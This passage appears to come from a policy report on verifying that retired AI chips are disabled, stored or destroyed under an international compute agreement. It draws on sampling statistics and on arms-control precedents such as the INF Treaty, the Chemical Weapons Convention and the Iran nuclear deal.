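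**Blown fuses.** A chip can contain microscopic fuses that a strong current permanently breaks. Ansari describes a tamper-proof case around the accelerator that would blow such fuses if somebody tried to open it. Repairing a fuse means rebuilding a tiny connection, which specialist laboratories can do with an ion beam when they correct prototype chips. If one machine could repair one chip a day, ten machines would need more than three months to repair the 1,030 A100s that a forbidden run requires. Repair would probably be hopeless if each die had many fuses spread across it.

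If the fuses are in a separate guard processor, a cheat could move the accelerator to a board without one. If a fuse only records a setting for the firmware to read, altered firmware might ignore it. Confirming that a fuse has blown is also hard, because the surest way is to take the chip apart and examine it under a microscope. Aarne and Petrie propose testing the self-disabling mechanism on a small random sample of new devices, which would at least show whether the design works.

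**Expired licences.** The most detailed design Ansari describes for chips with renewable licences has thousands of small security blocks, each of which would shut off an essential part of the processor when the licence expired. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Anyone trying to bypass the licence would have to defeat many blocks separately, unless the blocks shared a flaw.

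Whoever issues the licences could re-enable a chip disabled this way in minutes, and so could anyone who stole the signing key. An outsider would have to trust both the design and the people who hold the key. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of Intel's processors, which gives some reason for doubt. Ansari says these off-switches still need research and development. Estimates for related mechanisms run from 18 months to four years, plus another four years for wide deployment, so the off-switches would come too late for most A100s.

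A licence also might not stop the chip completely. In one scheme that Ansari cites, a chip with an expired licence still runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. About 32,500 H100s in that state, fewer than a large data centre has, could still do a 10^24 FLOP run in 90 days.

Governments may not accept a foreign body that can switch off their chips. This objection is weaker for retired hardware, since the owner has already said it doesn't need the chips.

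**Removing memory.** Removing the high-bandwidth memory from an accelerator would normally wreck the package, because the stacks do not unplug like the memory in an office computer. Reversing the removal would require new stacks and an advanced packaging line, both of which would be monitored under the Scher draft. An inspector could confirm the removal by opening the package or X-raying it. This is the most convincing way to disable existing chips, but it saves the owner almost nothing compared with destruction and leaves a working logic die.

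**Removing network links.** Operators can unplug the cables between servers in minutes and reconnect them just as quickly, so an inspector can confirm that they are disconnected only while on site. Manufacturers could instead build a limit into the chip. Ansari reports a proposal to keep traffic outside an approved group of chips below one gigabyte a second, but considers chip-level limits speculative. Ramasinghe and colleagues adapted existing models over connections of 200 megabits a second, about one-fortieth of that speed, so the limit would not prevent this kind of training. It also would not stop a group of chips from running a finished model.

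With any of these methods, an outsider learns very little from seeing a chip fail to run, because the owner could have loosened a connector or loaded faulty firmware shortly before the inspection. Inspectors therefore have to examine whatever is supposed to be stopping the chip and work out how someone could undo it.

### Switched off under inspection

Article VII of the Scher draft requires owners to turn off their chips if the technical body cannot be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work. Inspectors or other approved methods must then continually verify that the chips stay off. Scher and colleagues intended this for times when monitoring methods are not good enough, but verified shutdown would also suit owners who have no present use for their chips.

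Checking that a cluster is off is much easier than checking what it is computing. If someone secretly switched on 1,030 of the 9,600 A100s, the chips alone would draw about 410 kilowatts, and the electricity meter and room temperature would both reveal it. Aarne and Petrie suggest tamper-resistant cameras for installed clusters. These should be easier to accept in a hall where every machine is off, since there is no secret work for them to expose.

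Sealed storage goes a step further by removing the servers from the data centre. Inspectors count and test the servers, which then go into locked containers with seals that show if anyone has opened them. At 40 servers to a shipping container, the eBay cluster would need 30 containers. By comparison, Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites around the world. A seal does not stop anyone from opening a container, and a broken seal helps only if an inspector finds out in time. A camera or an electronic seal that raises an alarm would let inspectors find out sooner.

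A data centre whose servers have been removed for storage is closed down but not yet decommissioned. Removing its power supply and cooling as well would slow any attempt to restart it. Storing the chips far from any suitable building would also slow a restart, and inspectors could notice the convoy of lorries needed to move them.

How much these arrangements are worth depends largely on how quickly they can be undone. The times below are rough estimates for the 9,600 A100s:

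| State of the chips | What the owner would have to do | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|
| Licence expired | Get a new licence | Minutes |
| Switched off in place | Restore power and cooling, then test | Hours to days |
| Network cables removed | Refit and test the cables | Days |
| Servers in sealed storage | Move and reinstall 1,200 servers | Weeks |
| Sealed storage, no working data centre | Build or refit a site as well | Months or longer |
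| Fuses blown on every die | Repair each chip in a laboratory | Months, if possible at all |
| Destroyed | Obtain new chips | No restart possible |

The estimate for sealed storage assumes ten teams that each take two hours to install a server, which makes 240 hours of work. The technical body could replace such guesses with measurements by asking an operator to restart a small part of a stored cluster while inspectors watch.

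For training, even a short restart delay can be enough warning, because the cluster then needs about ten days to reach 10^24 FLOP. The Scher draft suggests that inspectors should be able to get to any declared cluster within 12 hours of reaching an international airport, so they could arrive well before the run finished. But if the owner already has a dangerous model, the cluster could run hundreds of copies of it as soon as it was on. The only warning would then be the restart time, which is very short for chips that are merely switched off.

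### Whether to keep the chips

Scher and colleagues argue against destroying the world's AI chips. They accept that destruction would increase "breakout time", the time between starting to build superintelligence and succeeding, because a rogue government would first have to make new chips, which is slow and hard to hide. But they think tracking chips and verifying how owners use them is feasible, so they do not think the longer breakout time is clearly worth losing everything useful the chips could do.

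Their argument is about chips in use. It is weaker for chips in storage, which do nothing useful until somebody takes them out. The main hope for stored chips is that they can be used again once better monitoring exists. Scher and colleagues expect secure on-chip mechanisms to take two to five years to develop and, optimistically, another one or two to fit to existing chips. A stored chip might therefore wait three to seven years.

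By then it may not be worth much. If its value fell by 28 per cent a year, the rate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, the change would be:

| Chip | Used price, March 2026 | After three years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB | $1,900 | about $710 | about $190 |
| H100 | $18,500 | about $6,900 | about $1,900 |

The owner would also have to pay for the storage space and perhaps the inspections. Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck argued in October that operators who fail to plan for their hardware's next use can end up with valuable but idle assets (Vincent, 2026, *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Her company handles such equipment, so she has an interest in making this claim, but the arithmetic supports it.

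The 28 per cent rate depends on better chips continuing to appear. Under an agreement that capped production, old chips might hold their value or rise in price, as A100s did in China. Storing chips would then be a better investment, but breaking the seals would also be more tempting.

The strongest objection to storage is that a country could leave the agreement, send the inspectors home, open the containers and have the chips running within weeks. By then, better algorithms might have made the chips far more useful than when they were stored. Storing chips in another member country would make them harder to take back, but few governments would send valuable hardware abroad, and the host might keep it.

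Destruction is therefore the better choice for the oldest chips. A used V100 sells for about $60, which would hardly cover a few years of storage and inspection, and nobody is likely to pay to fit it with new security hardware. The choice is less clear for the A100 and may depend on whether production is capped. An H100 is valuable enough to keep, but the agreement should set a date by which it must either return to monitored work or be shredded. Without such a date, owners would have little reason to choose destruction, and the members would slowly build a reserve of computing power that any of them could seize when leaving the agreement.

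## Checking that the declared chips were destroyed

Most of the checking has to happen before the chips are shredded, because shredding also destroys the evidence of what they were. Once 9,600 A100s are in pieces, an inspector can confirm that the pieces are small enough, but not that they came from A100s, that the A100s worked, or that there were 9,600 of them.

### The elimination facility

The most specific proposal for these checks is a few lines in an appendix to Baker's study of nuclear inspections. To catch false reports that chips have been melted, inspectors would be present while workers followed a set procedure, and unattended surveillance equipment would also monitor the process. As an alternative, Baker suggests a compulsory storage period before destruction, so that the chips are already unusable or obsolete when they are destroyed.

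A fixed procedure matters as much as the inspectors, because someone who knows that every crate goes straight from the scales to the shredder will notice if one goes to a side room.

Baker leaves open who would run the facility. Aarne and Petrie would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and most of their suggestions for making a chip factory trustworthy would also apply to a destruction facility. They suggest cameras, background checks on staff, and having one representative of each major bloc on site at all times. They would also send new guarantee processors to randomly chosen testing facilities. If an international body randomly chose the shredding plant for each lot of old chips, an owner who had bribed the staff at one plant could not count on having the chips sent there.

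Aarne and Petrie also want authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat the production process. At a shredding plant, such a team could try to get a few dummy chips recorded as destroyed. The team's success rate would be better evidence of the plant's reliability than any written procedure.

Baker would require data centres and storage sites to hold chips for a minimum time between receiving and shipping them. Otherwise an operator could answer any request to see a chip by saying it had just left. Elimination facilities need this rule even more, because nobody can disprove an operator's claim to have shredded a chip an hour ago. If chips had to wait there for a few days, inspectors could arrive unannounced and ask to see any chip on the list.

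### Matching the declaration with the records

The owner first declares each chip's model, serial number and location, and whether it works. Inspectors compare this list with the register and the manufacturer's records. A computer can do this comparison, so inspectors can check every chip. The comparison catches declarations that the records contradict, such as those listing a serial number that Nvidia never issued, a chip that belongs to somebody else, or a chip that another certificate already lists as destroyed.

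The list should include each processor's electronic identity as well as the number printed on its board, since repairers can move a processor to another board. The owner also has to finalise the list before learning which chips the inspectors want to see. To show that the list hasn't changed, the owner can give the inspectors a signed hash of it in advance and the list itself on the day of the inspection. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI data centres, proposes signed hashes for records of what chips have been computing.

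Matching records do not prove that the chips are there. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges over a scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to China (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and the defendants had huge quantities of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped on. It says the defendants then put thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposedly storing the real servers.

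The dummies were displayed for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, and some were used again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, a contractor and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, then attached them to the dummies and their boxes. In October 2026 the contractor pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The charges against the other two defendants are still allegations.

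Dummies would be even more useful to someone making a false claim of destruction, because the shredder would destroy them. Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, which supports Baker's case for unattended equipment. But an inspector who plugged in a few of the servers would have found the problem in minutes.

### Testing that the chips are genuine

The quickest test uses the secret key inside the chip, as location checks do. Inspectors send the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspectors check the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy with a copied label fails because it has no key. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the Chip Security Act, points out that modern GPUs already have "remote attestation", which uses such signatures to prove facts about a chip.

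Some chips can use a physically unclonable function instead of a stored key. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences between chips. The manufacturer records the output at the factory, and inspectors later check that the chip still produces it. The method only works if the manufacturer planned for it, so it would be little help with six-year-old A100s.

Governments may not accept either test as proof. China, for instance, might suspect that an American company would vouch for fake chips if the US government asked it to. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues more generally that no government should trust advanced chips made by its rival, even after inspecting them. It says keys and unclonable functions are useful but should never be the only layer of defence.

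A test calculation requires less trust in the manufacturer. Suppose inspectors supply two grids of random numbers, each 50,000 by 50,000, and ask the chip to multiply them. This takes

2 × 50,000³ = 2.5 × 10^14 operations

A test calculation that takes an A100 0.8 seconds at top 16-bit speed takes a V100 2 seconds. Both chips are slower in practice, but the gap is wide enough for a time limit to expose a V100 labeled as an A100. Inspectors can check whether the chip has the declared 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory by filling it with random data and reading the data back. They should connect the chip to their own computer, with no outside connection, so that another machine cannot supply the answers.

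Privacy is hardly a problem, because the owner can wipe every chip beforehand.

If the chips are still in their racks, they can all run these tests at once, so inspectors don't need to test only a sample. Physical examination is slower, so inspectors would probably do it for only some of the chips. They can weigh a processor package and compare an X-ray of it with a reference image, which would reveal an empty package, missing memory stacks or a die of the wrong size.

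### Chips that arrive dead

Dead chips cannot sign a number or do multiplications, and there may be many of them. In Cao and colleagues' cluster, 6.25 per cent of the used V100s failed in one year. At that rate, a batch of 9,600 chips would include 600 dead ones after a year. If inspectors accepted dead chips by their labels alone, an owner could keep working chips by reporting them as dead and sending scrap in their place.

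Inspectors only need to establish that a dead chip's important parts are present, so they don't have to repair it. An X-ray can show whether the package still contains a logic die and memory stacks of the right size. For a few chips, inspectors could also open the package and compare the die's layout under a microscope with the manufacturer's design. These checks catch boards without a processor, emptied packages, and cheaper chips with new labels.

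Inspectors cannot always tell which A100 they are looking at. An owner could keep a working A100 and hand over a dead one from somewhere else. The best defence is to count dead chips when the register begins, including those in repair shops and scrapyards, so that any dead A100 used as a substitute will be missing from its own entry. The Scher draft's rule that broken chips count as working until they are destroyed has the same effect, at least for chips already on the register.

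Failure rates are another clue. If one data centre reports that 20 per cent of its A100s are dead while similar ones report 6 per cent, inspectors should examine more of its failures. If inspectors can't identify a chip, they could shred it but refuse to certify its destruction. The chip's entry would then stay on the register as a loss, and under a production cap the owner could not claim a replacement.

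### From the seal to the ledger

After a chip passes its tests, somebody could swap it before it reaches the shredder. To prevent this, inspectors can put the tested servers in sealed containers and photograph the numbered seals. If a seal is broken or doesn't match the photographs on arrival, everything in the container needs testing again.

Seals have limits because a government can secretly practise defeating them on copies. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, full protection against tampering by a highly capable opponent is unlikely in the near future, so guards, cameras or sensors must also watch the equipment. Keeping the sealed period short also makes sense.

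Baker lists video cameras, GPS devices and secure vehicles for the journey, and would limit how long chips can be in transit. Scher and Thiergart propose that companies document every transfer and storage period in the supply chain for new chips. The same records for retired chips would show who was responsible for the chips when any went missing, and would reveal delays, such as a lorry taking eight hours for a three-hour trip.

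Electronic tracking is less useful at this stage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes one verification mechanism that reveals little while chips are being shipped or warehoused. It suggests using electronic checks to detect anomalies first, then following up with video or a visit.

Weighing the containers detects only crude theft. Forty A100 servers weigh about 4.8 tonnes, so a scale accurate to 1 per cent would reveal a missing server but could miss the removal of all 320 processor packages, which together weigh about 32 kilograms.

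At the elimination facility, inspectors check the seals, count the servers and test a random sample again. This repeat test helps detect swaps made during transport, while having results from before shipping keeps the owner from blaming every failure on the journey. Workers then remove the processor packages and feed them into the shredder while a camera records the number on each. Someone must also watch the doors, because a 100-gram package is small enough to be carried out in a pocket.

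Inspectors can check the residue to confirm that the shredder worked properly. They sieve samples to find oversized pieces, and X-ray or examine these for intact dies and memory. They can also compare the weight of the debris with the weight of what went in. If 51 packages were missing from a batch of 9,600, the debris would be about 5 kilograms short of 960, which is noticeable. If workers shredded whole servers instead, the same 5 kilograms would be missing from 144 tonnes, and lost dust alone could easily hide the difference.

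The register should change only after the destruction has been verified. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body receives a destruction certificate, but the draft does not specify its contents. A useful certificate would list each chip's serial number and electronic identity, its test results, the seal numbers, the witnesses and the batch of residue. The register would mark the chip as destroyed but keep its entry, so that an owner could not claim the same chip twice, perhaps to get two replacements under a production cap.

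### How many chips to test

When a test is too slow to use on every chip, inspectors must decide how many to test. Krieger and Burr, who work at the IAEA, explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* how the agency makes this choice. It considers the probability of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects to supply a significant quantity of nuclear material. Inspectors do not have to find every defective item, because one is enough to start an investigation.

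For a lot of N chips that contains k false ones, the chance that a random sample of n misses them all is approximately

(1 − n/N)^k

Each false chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, and all k of them have to stay out. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, the sample they need is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/k))

In the eBay cluster, N is 9,600. The 16-H100 threshold in the Scher draft corresponds to 51 A100s, so k is 51. For a 95 per cent detection probability, β is 0.05. The 51st root of 0.05 is about 0.943, so n is about 9,600 × 0.057, or 548. The exact calculation, which accounts for the lot shrinking as inspectors remove chips, gives 547.

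The sample has to grow quickly if smaller numbers of false chips matter:

| False chips | What they could do if they worked | Tests for 95% detection | Tests for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,030 | Reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 27 | 41 |
| 51 | Match 16 H100s | 547 | 827 |
| 13 | Hold one of the largest downloadable models | 1,975 | 2,862 |
| 8 | Fill one server | 2,998 | 4,200 |
| 1 | Very little alone | 9,120 | 9,504 |

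Inspectors can catch a theft large enough for a forbidden training run in a morning, but catching the theft of a single chip takes nearly as long as testing the whole lot. Physically examining 547 chips at ten minutes each would take about 91 hours, so five inspectors could finish in two or three days.

Sampling works particularly well for dead chips. Suppose every working chip in the lot passes an electronic test and the other 600 are dead. Any false items must then be among those 600. If there are 51 false items, examining 33 of the 600 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If there are only 13, the same chance requires examining 123.

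The formula also applies to the debris. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 51 intact dies, inspectors would have to search about 5.7 per cent of it. That is 55 kilograms if workers removed the packages before shredding, but about 8 tonnes if they shredded whole servers.

These figures are correct only if the test detects every false chip. If it detects only 80 per cent of them, the inspectors need about 685 tests instead of 547. The owner must also be unable to predict or influence which chips are chosen, which is why the list has to be final before the draw.

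A cheat can also spread false chips over many lots. Suppose a country sends ten lots of 9,600 chips to the shredder in a year, with 51 false chips among them. If inspectors divide their 547 tests among the ten lots, their chance of catching at least one false chip falls to about 25 per cent. To keep it at 95 per cent, they have to test 5.7 per cent of every lot, or nearly 5,500 chips a year. The agreement should therefore set k as the number of false chips that matter per country per year, rather than per lot.

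Aarne and Petrie propose a much lower rate for new devices, with detailed tests on one in every thousand. They calculate that this would catch a batch of 1,000 compromised devices 63 per cent of the time. At the same rate, inspectors would have only about a 5 per cent chance of catching any of 51 false chips. The rate may be reasonable for detailed imaging of a new chip, but it is far too low for a simple check on an old one.

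A detection probability below 95 per cent may still be enough to deter cheating. A cheat who wants to stay hidden has to weigh the gain against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. With 130 tests, inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one of 51 false chips. Someone who hid that many in each of five lots would have a 97 per cent chance of getting caught at least once. Whether that deters a cheat depends on the penalty, and a government that plans to leave the agreement soon may not care much about penalties.

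Sampling can also turn up honest mistakes. If a careless technician has mislabelled ten chips in the lot, a sample of 547 will include at least one of them 44 per cent of the time. Treating each such find as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but accepting every excuse would let cheats explain away dummies. The parties therefore need to agree in advance how to respond to a mismatch. One reasonable rule would be to stop the shredder after any unexplained mismatch until inspectors have tested the whole lot. The full results would let them distinguish ten scattered labelling errors from 51 dummies.

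### Chips that nobody declared

All these checks could work perfectly and still leave a country with far more chips than the agreement intends, because they apply only to chips that somebody has declared. If u is the share of the true stock that nobody counted and d is the share of declared chips that owners destroy, the share of the true stock that remains is

u + (1 − u) × (1 − d)

Suppose the parties agree to destroy 90 per cent of their chips, but 5 per cent of the stock was never counted. The remainder is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14.5 per cent. So about 15 per cent of the true stock is left instead of 10, nearly half as much again as the parties intended. The problem gets worse as the cuts get deeper:

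| Declared chips destroyed | Left if all were counted | Left if 1% were uncounted | Left if 5% were uncounted | Left if 10% were uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 19% |
| 99% | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 10.9% |

Five per cent is a realistic figure for the share of chips that might stay unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that a serious effort to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips might still miss about a million. If 90 per cent of the traced chips were then destroyed, about 2.9 million chips would remain in total, instead of the 2 million that would remain if every chip had been traced. Inspectors would not know where a third of the remaining chips were.

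The parties could start by destroying a modest share of their chips, since a small error does little harm when the cut is small. They could then make deeper cuts only as investigators trace more of the stock.

They should also use production and sales records to work out how many chips each country has to destroy, rather than requiring a percentage of whatever it declares. If the cut were a percentage of declared chips, every ten chips that a country hid would save nine from the shredder. Suppose the records show that a country has a million chips, so it has to destroy 900,000. If it hides 50,000, it still has to shred 900,000 genuine chips, leaving it with the intended 100,000 in total. This fails if the hidden chips are also missing from the records, for example because they came from a secret factory or through smugglers.

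The history of nuclear inspections suggests that hidden stocks deserve at least as much attention as the elimination facilities. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. States that cheated on a large scale built undeclared facilities instead. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA investigated such facilities mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq was a special case because its defeat in the Gulf War had given inspectors unusual powers.

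For hidden chips, Baker and colleagues similarly look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. None of these depends on the declarations, but Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. A locked warehouse of switched-off A100s needs very few people, so it could stay secret for longer than a hidden data centre with thousands of chips, which needs engineers, electricians and guards, any of whom might talk.

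### Waiting instead of watching

Baker's alternative to witnessed elimination is a compulsory storage period. One attraction is that if the chips are worthless by the time they reach the elimination facility, theft there hardly matters.

The first difficulty is that chips do not become unusable in storage. They wear out slowly even in use, and should last longer switched off in a dry warehouse. They would therefore have to be stored until they were obsolete, and the obvious choice of period is about the four-year frontier lifespan.

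But better algorithms would make the chips more useful while they were in storage. Today, 9,600 A100s are less than a tenth of the number needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model in 90 days. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, they would be more than seven times the number needed after four years in storage. Chips stolen on the way to the shredder would therefore be more useful to the thief than they were when they entered the warehouse.

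Storage works better if the only worry is that someone will overtake the leading developers. Baker's hypothetical treaty covers cutting-edge chips, and storage is reasonable for that purpose as long as the agreement lets the frontier keep advancing.

Market prices offer little support for a fixed period, because buyers in China were still paying nearly the launch price for A100s in June 2026.

Storage would not save much inspection either. Inspectors would have to make sure that the chips stay in the warehouse, using the same seals, cameras and random tests that would protect them on the way to a shredder. Shredding the eBay cluster would take about four weeks of observation, while storing it for four years would take more than 200. After those four years, inspectors would still have to confirm that the original chips were there.

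Requiring a wait of days or weeks before destruction is worthwhile because it gives inspectors time to choose a sample and make surprise visits, but a wait of several years mostly gives the owner more time to change its mind.

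## What treaty eliminations and electronics recycling show

No government has destroyed AI chips under a treaty, so nobody knows how well inspectors could verify it. But governments have destroyed thousands of missiles and tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons in front of foreign inspectors. Companies routinely dispose of old computers, often with only a certificate as evidence that they were destroyed. The treaties have a much better record, largely because the inspectors had reasons to be suspicious.

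### Cutting up missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,500 miles. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under the treaty, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The deadline for eliminating the longer-range missiles was June 1991.

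The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) required an inspector from the other country to record the type and number of items just before elimination began, and allowed the inspector to look inside the launch canisters. Crews then burned or blew up the solid-fuel missiles and crushed what was left. They cut the launchers' lifting gear into two roughly equal pieces "at locations that are not assembly joints", presumably so that nobody could bolt the halves back together. They also cut at least 78 centimetres off the back of each SS-20 launcher, the truck that carried the Soviet SS-20 missile. Afterwards, a representative of each country signed a record of what had been eliminated.

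The rule about joints applies well to chips, since a repair shop can solder a loose processor onto another board but cannot easily rejoin cut silicon.

The protocol also let a missile's owner remove and keep the nuclear warhead device and the guidance system before the missile reached the elimination site. This was consistent with the treaty's purpose, because the treaty limited missiles rather than warheads. The same rule would defeat the purpose of a chip agreement, because the owner could keep the processors while inspectors watched the destruction of empty server cases.

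The protocol also dealt with several awkward cases:

- **Training missiles.** Both countries had to destroy these too, although they were not weapons. Dummy servers have already helped smugglers deceive inspectors, so a chip agreement should require owners to declare any replicas and destroy them.
- **Accidents.** The owner had 48 hours to report a lost or accidentally destroyed item, and the other country could inspect the place where it happened. After a data-centre fire, inspectors could similarly look for the remains of the chips.
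- **Museums.** Each country could put up to 15 missiles on display after making them unusable. A similar allowance for chips would be harmless.
- **New methods.** The two governments could agree on different procedures that achieved the same result, without amending the treaty. Chip designs change every year or two, so this flexibility would be essential.

Inspectors also had to make sure that nobody was building new missiles to replace the old ones. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that the treaty allowed. An SS-20 could have left the factory hidden inside an SS-25 (Moscow Times, 2012). *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet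 inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a shredding plant would have to check more than trucks, because a processor package fits in a pocket.

The INF Treaty ended in 2019, long after the old missiles had been destroyed. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, the first Trump administration withdrew because of a Russian violation. The violation was a new type of missile, not an old one that had escaped destruction. Baker found no known major failures in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty and its successors, START I and New START. In the few known cases where a government attempted a serious violation, the other side detected it.

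### How much has to be destroyed

START I, signed in 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers instead of banning them, so it needed rules for converting weapons as well as destroying them. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) contains those rules. Russia checked some of the eliminations by satellite. The United States cut up old B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open to be photographed.

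Russia later accused the United States of improperly destroying its MX missiles. The dispute seems to have been over how much of each missile had to be destroyed. The United States said it was complying. The complaint was still before the treaty's joint commission when the Arms Control Association reported it. START I expired in 2009.

A counting rule reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) shows how such a dispute can arise. If a country stores a missile in separate stages, the first stage counts as the missile, so destroying it can take the missile off the accounts while the upper stages still exist. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported taking eight Trident II first stages off the New START accounts, four through the treaty's elimination procedures and four by test-firing them on the ground.

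Counting only one essential part is convenient. But if a chip agreement counted only logic dies, its members could argue about leftover memory stacks, as Russia and the United States argued about the MX missile.

Under the same text, a launch canister that has left the factory with a missile inside counts as containing one until somebody launches the missile or removes it for elimination. Chip accounting could usefully copy this rule by counting an eight-chip server as eight chips until inspectors have seen the processors removed. An owner could not then explain a shortage by saying that some of the servers had always been empty.

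New START, the last of these treaties, also shows what happens when one side stops reporting. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending the required notifications. The State Department said it had lost a principal means of learning what Russia was eliminating as a result. Even so, its reports found no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired in February 2026.

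American officials could reach that judgement partly because satellites can still see missile silos, submarines and bomber bases. If a country stopped reporting its retired chips, no satellite could count the A100s in its warehouses. A chip agreement should therefore treat a failure to report as a serious violation, without waiting for proof that chips have gone missing.

### Destroying chemicals by the tonne

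Chemical weapons are a better comparison for destroying chips in bulk. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, defines destruction by its result. The owner must convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into something unsuitable for weapons and make shells and bombs permanently unusable. Governments can choose any method except dumping the chemicals in water, burying them or burning them in open pits. A chip agreement could do the same by setting a maximum fragment size and banning a few unreliable methods, such as drilling a single hole.

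Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) first check the declared stocks in storage, and can seal them. They then have access to the destruction plant whenever it is operating. They can watch the process, read its instruments and take samples to confirm what goes in and comes out. Inspectors cannot check every litre at a plant that handles thousands of tonnes, so they verify the flow as well as individual containers.

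Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its share, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023, and the OPCW then confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed.

The main dispute was about time. The convention allowed ten years, with an extension of up to five, so destruction should have been finished by April 2012. Russia and the United States both missed that date. Over Iran's objection, the other members let them continue with extra reporting, and the work ended eleven years late. Inspectors could see the destruction progressing, so the delay looked more like an engineering problem than cheating.

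Chips could present a similar amount of work. Suppose governments agreed to destroy 90 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted. An A100 server weighs about 15 kilograms for each chip in it, so at that weight the job would be

18.2 million × 15 kg ≈ 273,000 tonnes

That is nearly four times the weight of all the declared chemical agents. The processor packages, at 100 grams each, would weigh only about 1,800 tonnes, but removing them at ten minutes each would take about three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people. Shredded circuit boards are far less dangerous than nerve gas, so none of this requires the special plants that made chemical destruction so slow.

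Delays in destruction would matter more for chips than for chemical weapons, however. Chemical agents tend to deteriorate in storage, and an old leaking shell is mainly a danger to the people guarding it, but stored chips become more useful as algorithms improve. The agreement should therefore require owners to destroy the most capable chips first, or at least to keep chips under seal until they are destroyed.

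The convention's worst failure involved undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped destroy. In April 2017, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors had verified the destruction of what Syria declared, but the declaration was incomplete.

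### Spare centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is particularly relevant to a cap on chips because it covered machines that often break down. Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The deal left 6,104 of them, all of the oldest type, the IR-1, in place at two sites. Iran moved the other 13,000 or so into storage at its Natanz plant, where the IAEA monitored them continuously.

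Annex I of the deal let Iran take IR-1s out of storage only to replace failed or damaged ones. It could start making new IR-1s only if the stock of spares fell to 500, and then only fast enough to keep up with breakdowns. If s is the number of spares in stock and f is the average number of machines that fail in a month, the rule was

new machines in a month ≤ the smaller of f and 500 − s

A similar rule would let a chip owner keep a capped data centre running without building up a reserve. If 6.25 per cent of an owner's 100,000 chips failed each year, as in Cao and colleagues' cluster of used V100s, the owner would need about 520 replacements a month.

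However, the owner has a reason to exaggerate f. If it reported a 10 per cent failure rate, it would get about 830 replacements a month and gain 3,750 extra chips in a year, enough A100s for three forbidden training runs at once. The obvious remedy is to exchange chips one for one, as some garages do with car parts. The owner would get a replacement only after handing in a dead chip with the right identity, which inspectors would then send to be shredded.

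Iran also started with a large stock of spares, with roughly two IR-1s in storage for every one still installed. It didn't need that many for repairs, but storing the machines was presumably easier for Iran to accept than destroying them.

The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had removed the centrifuges as agreed, and the arrangement worked while both sides kept to the deal. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year and put some of the stored centrifuges back into use. In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA's cameras removed. The agency later said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, meaning it could no longer reconstruct a reliable count. United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025.

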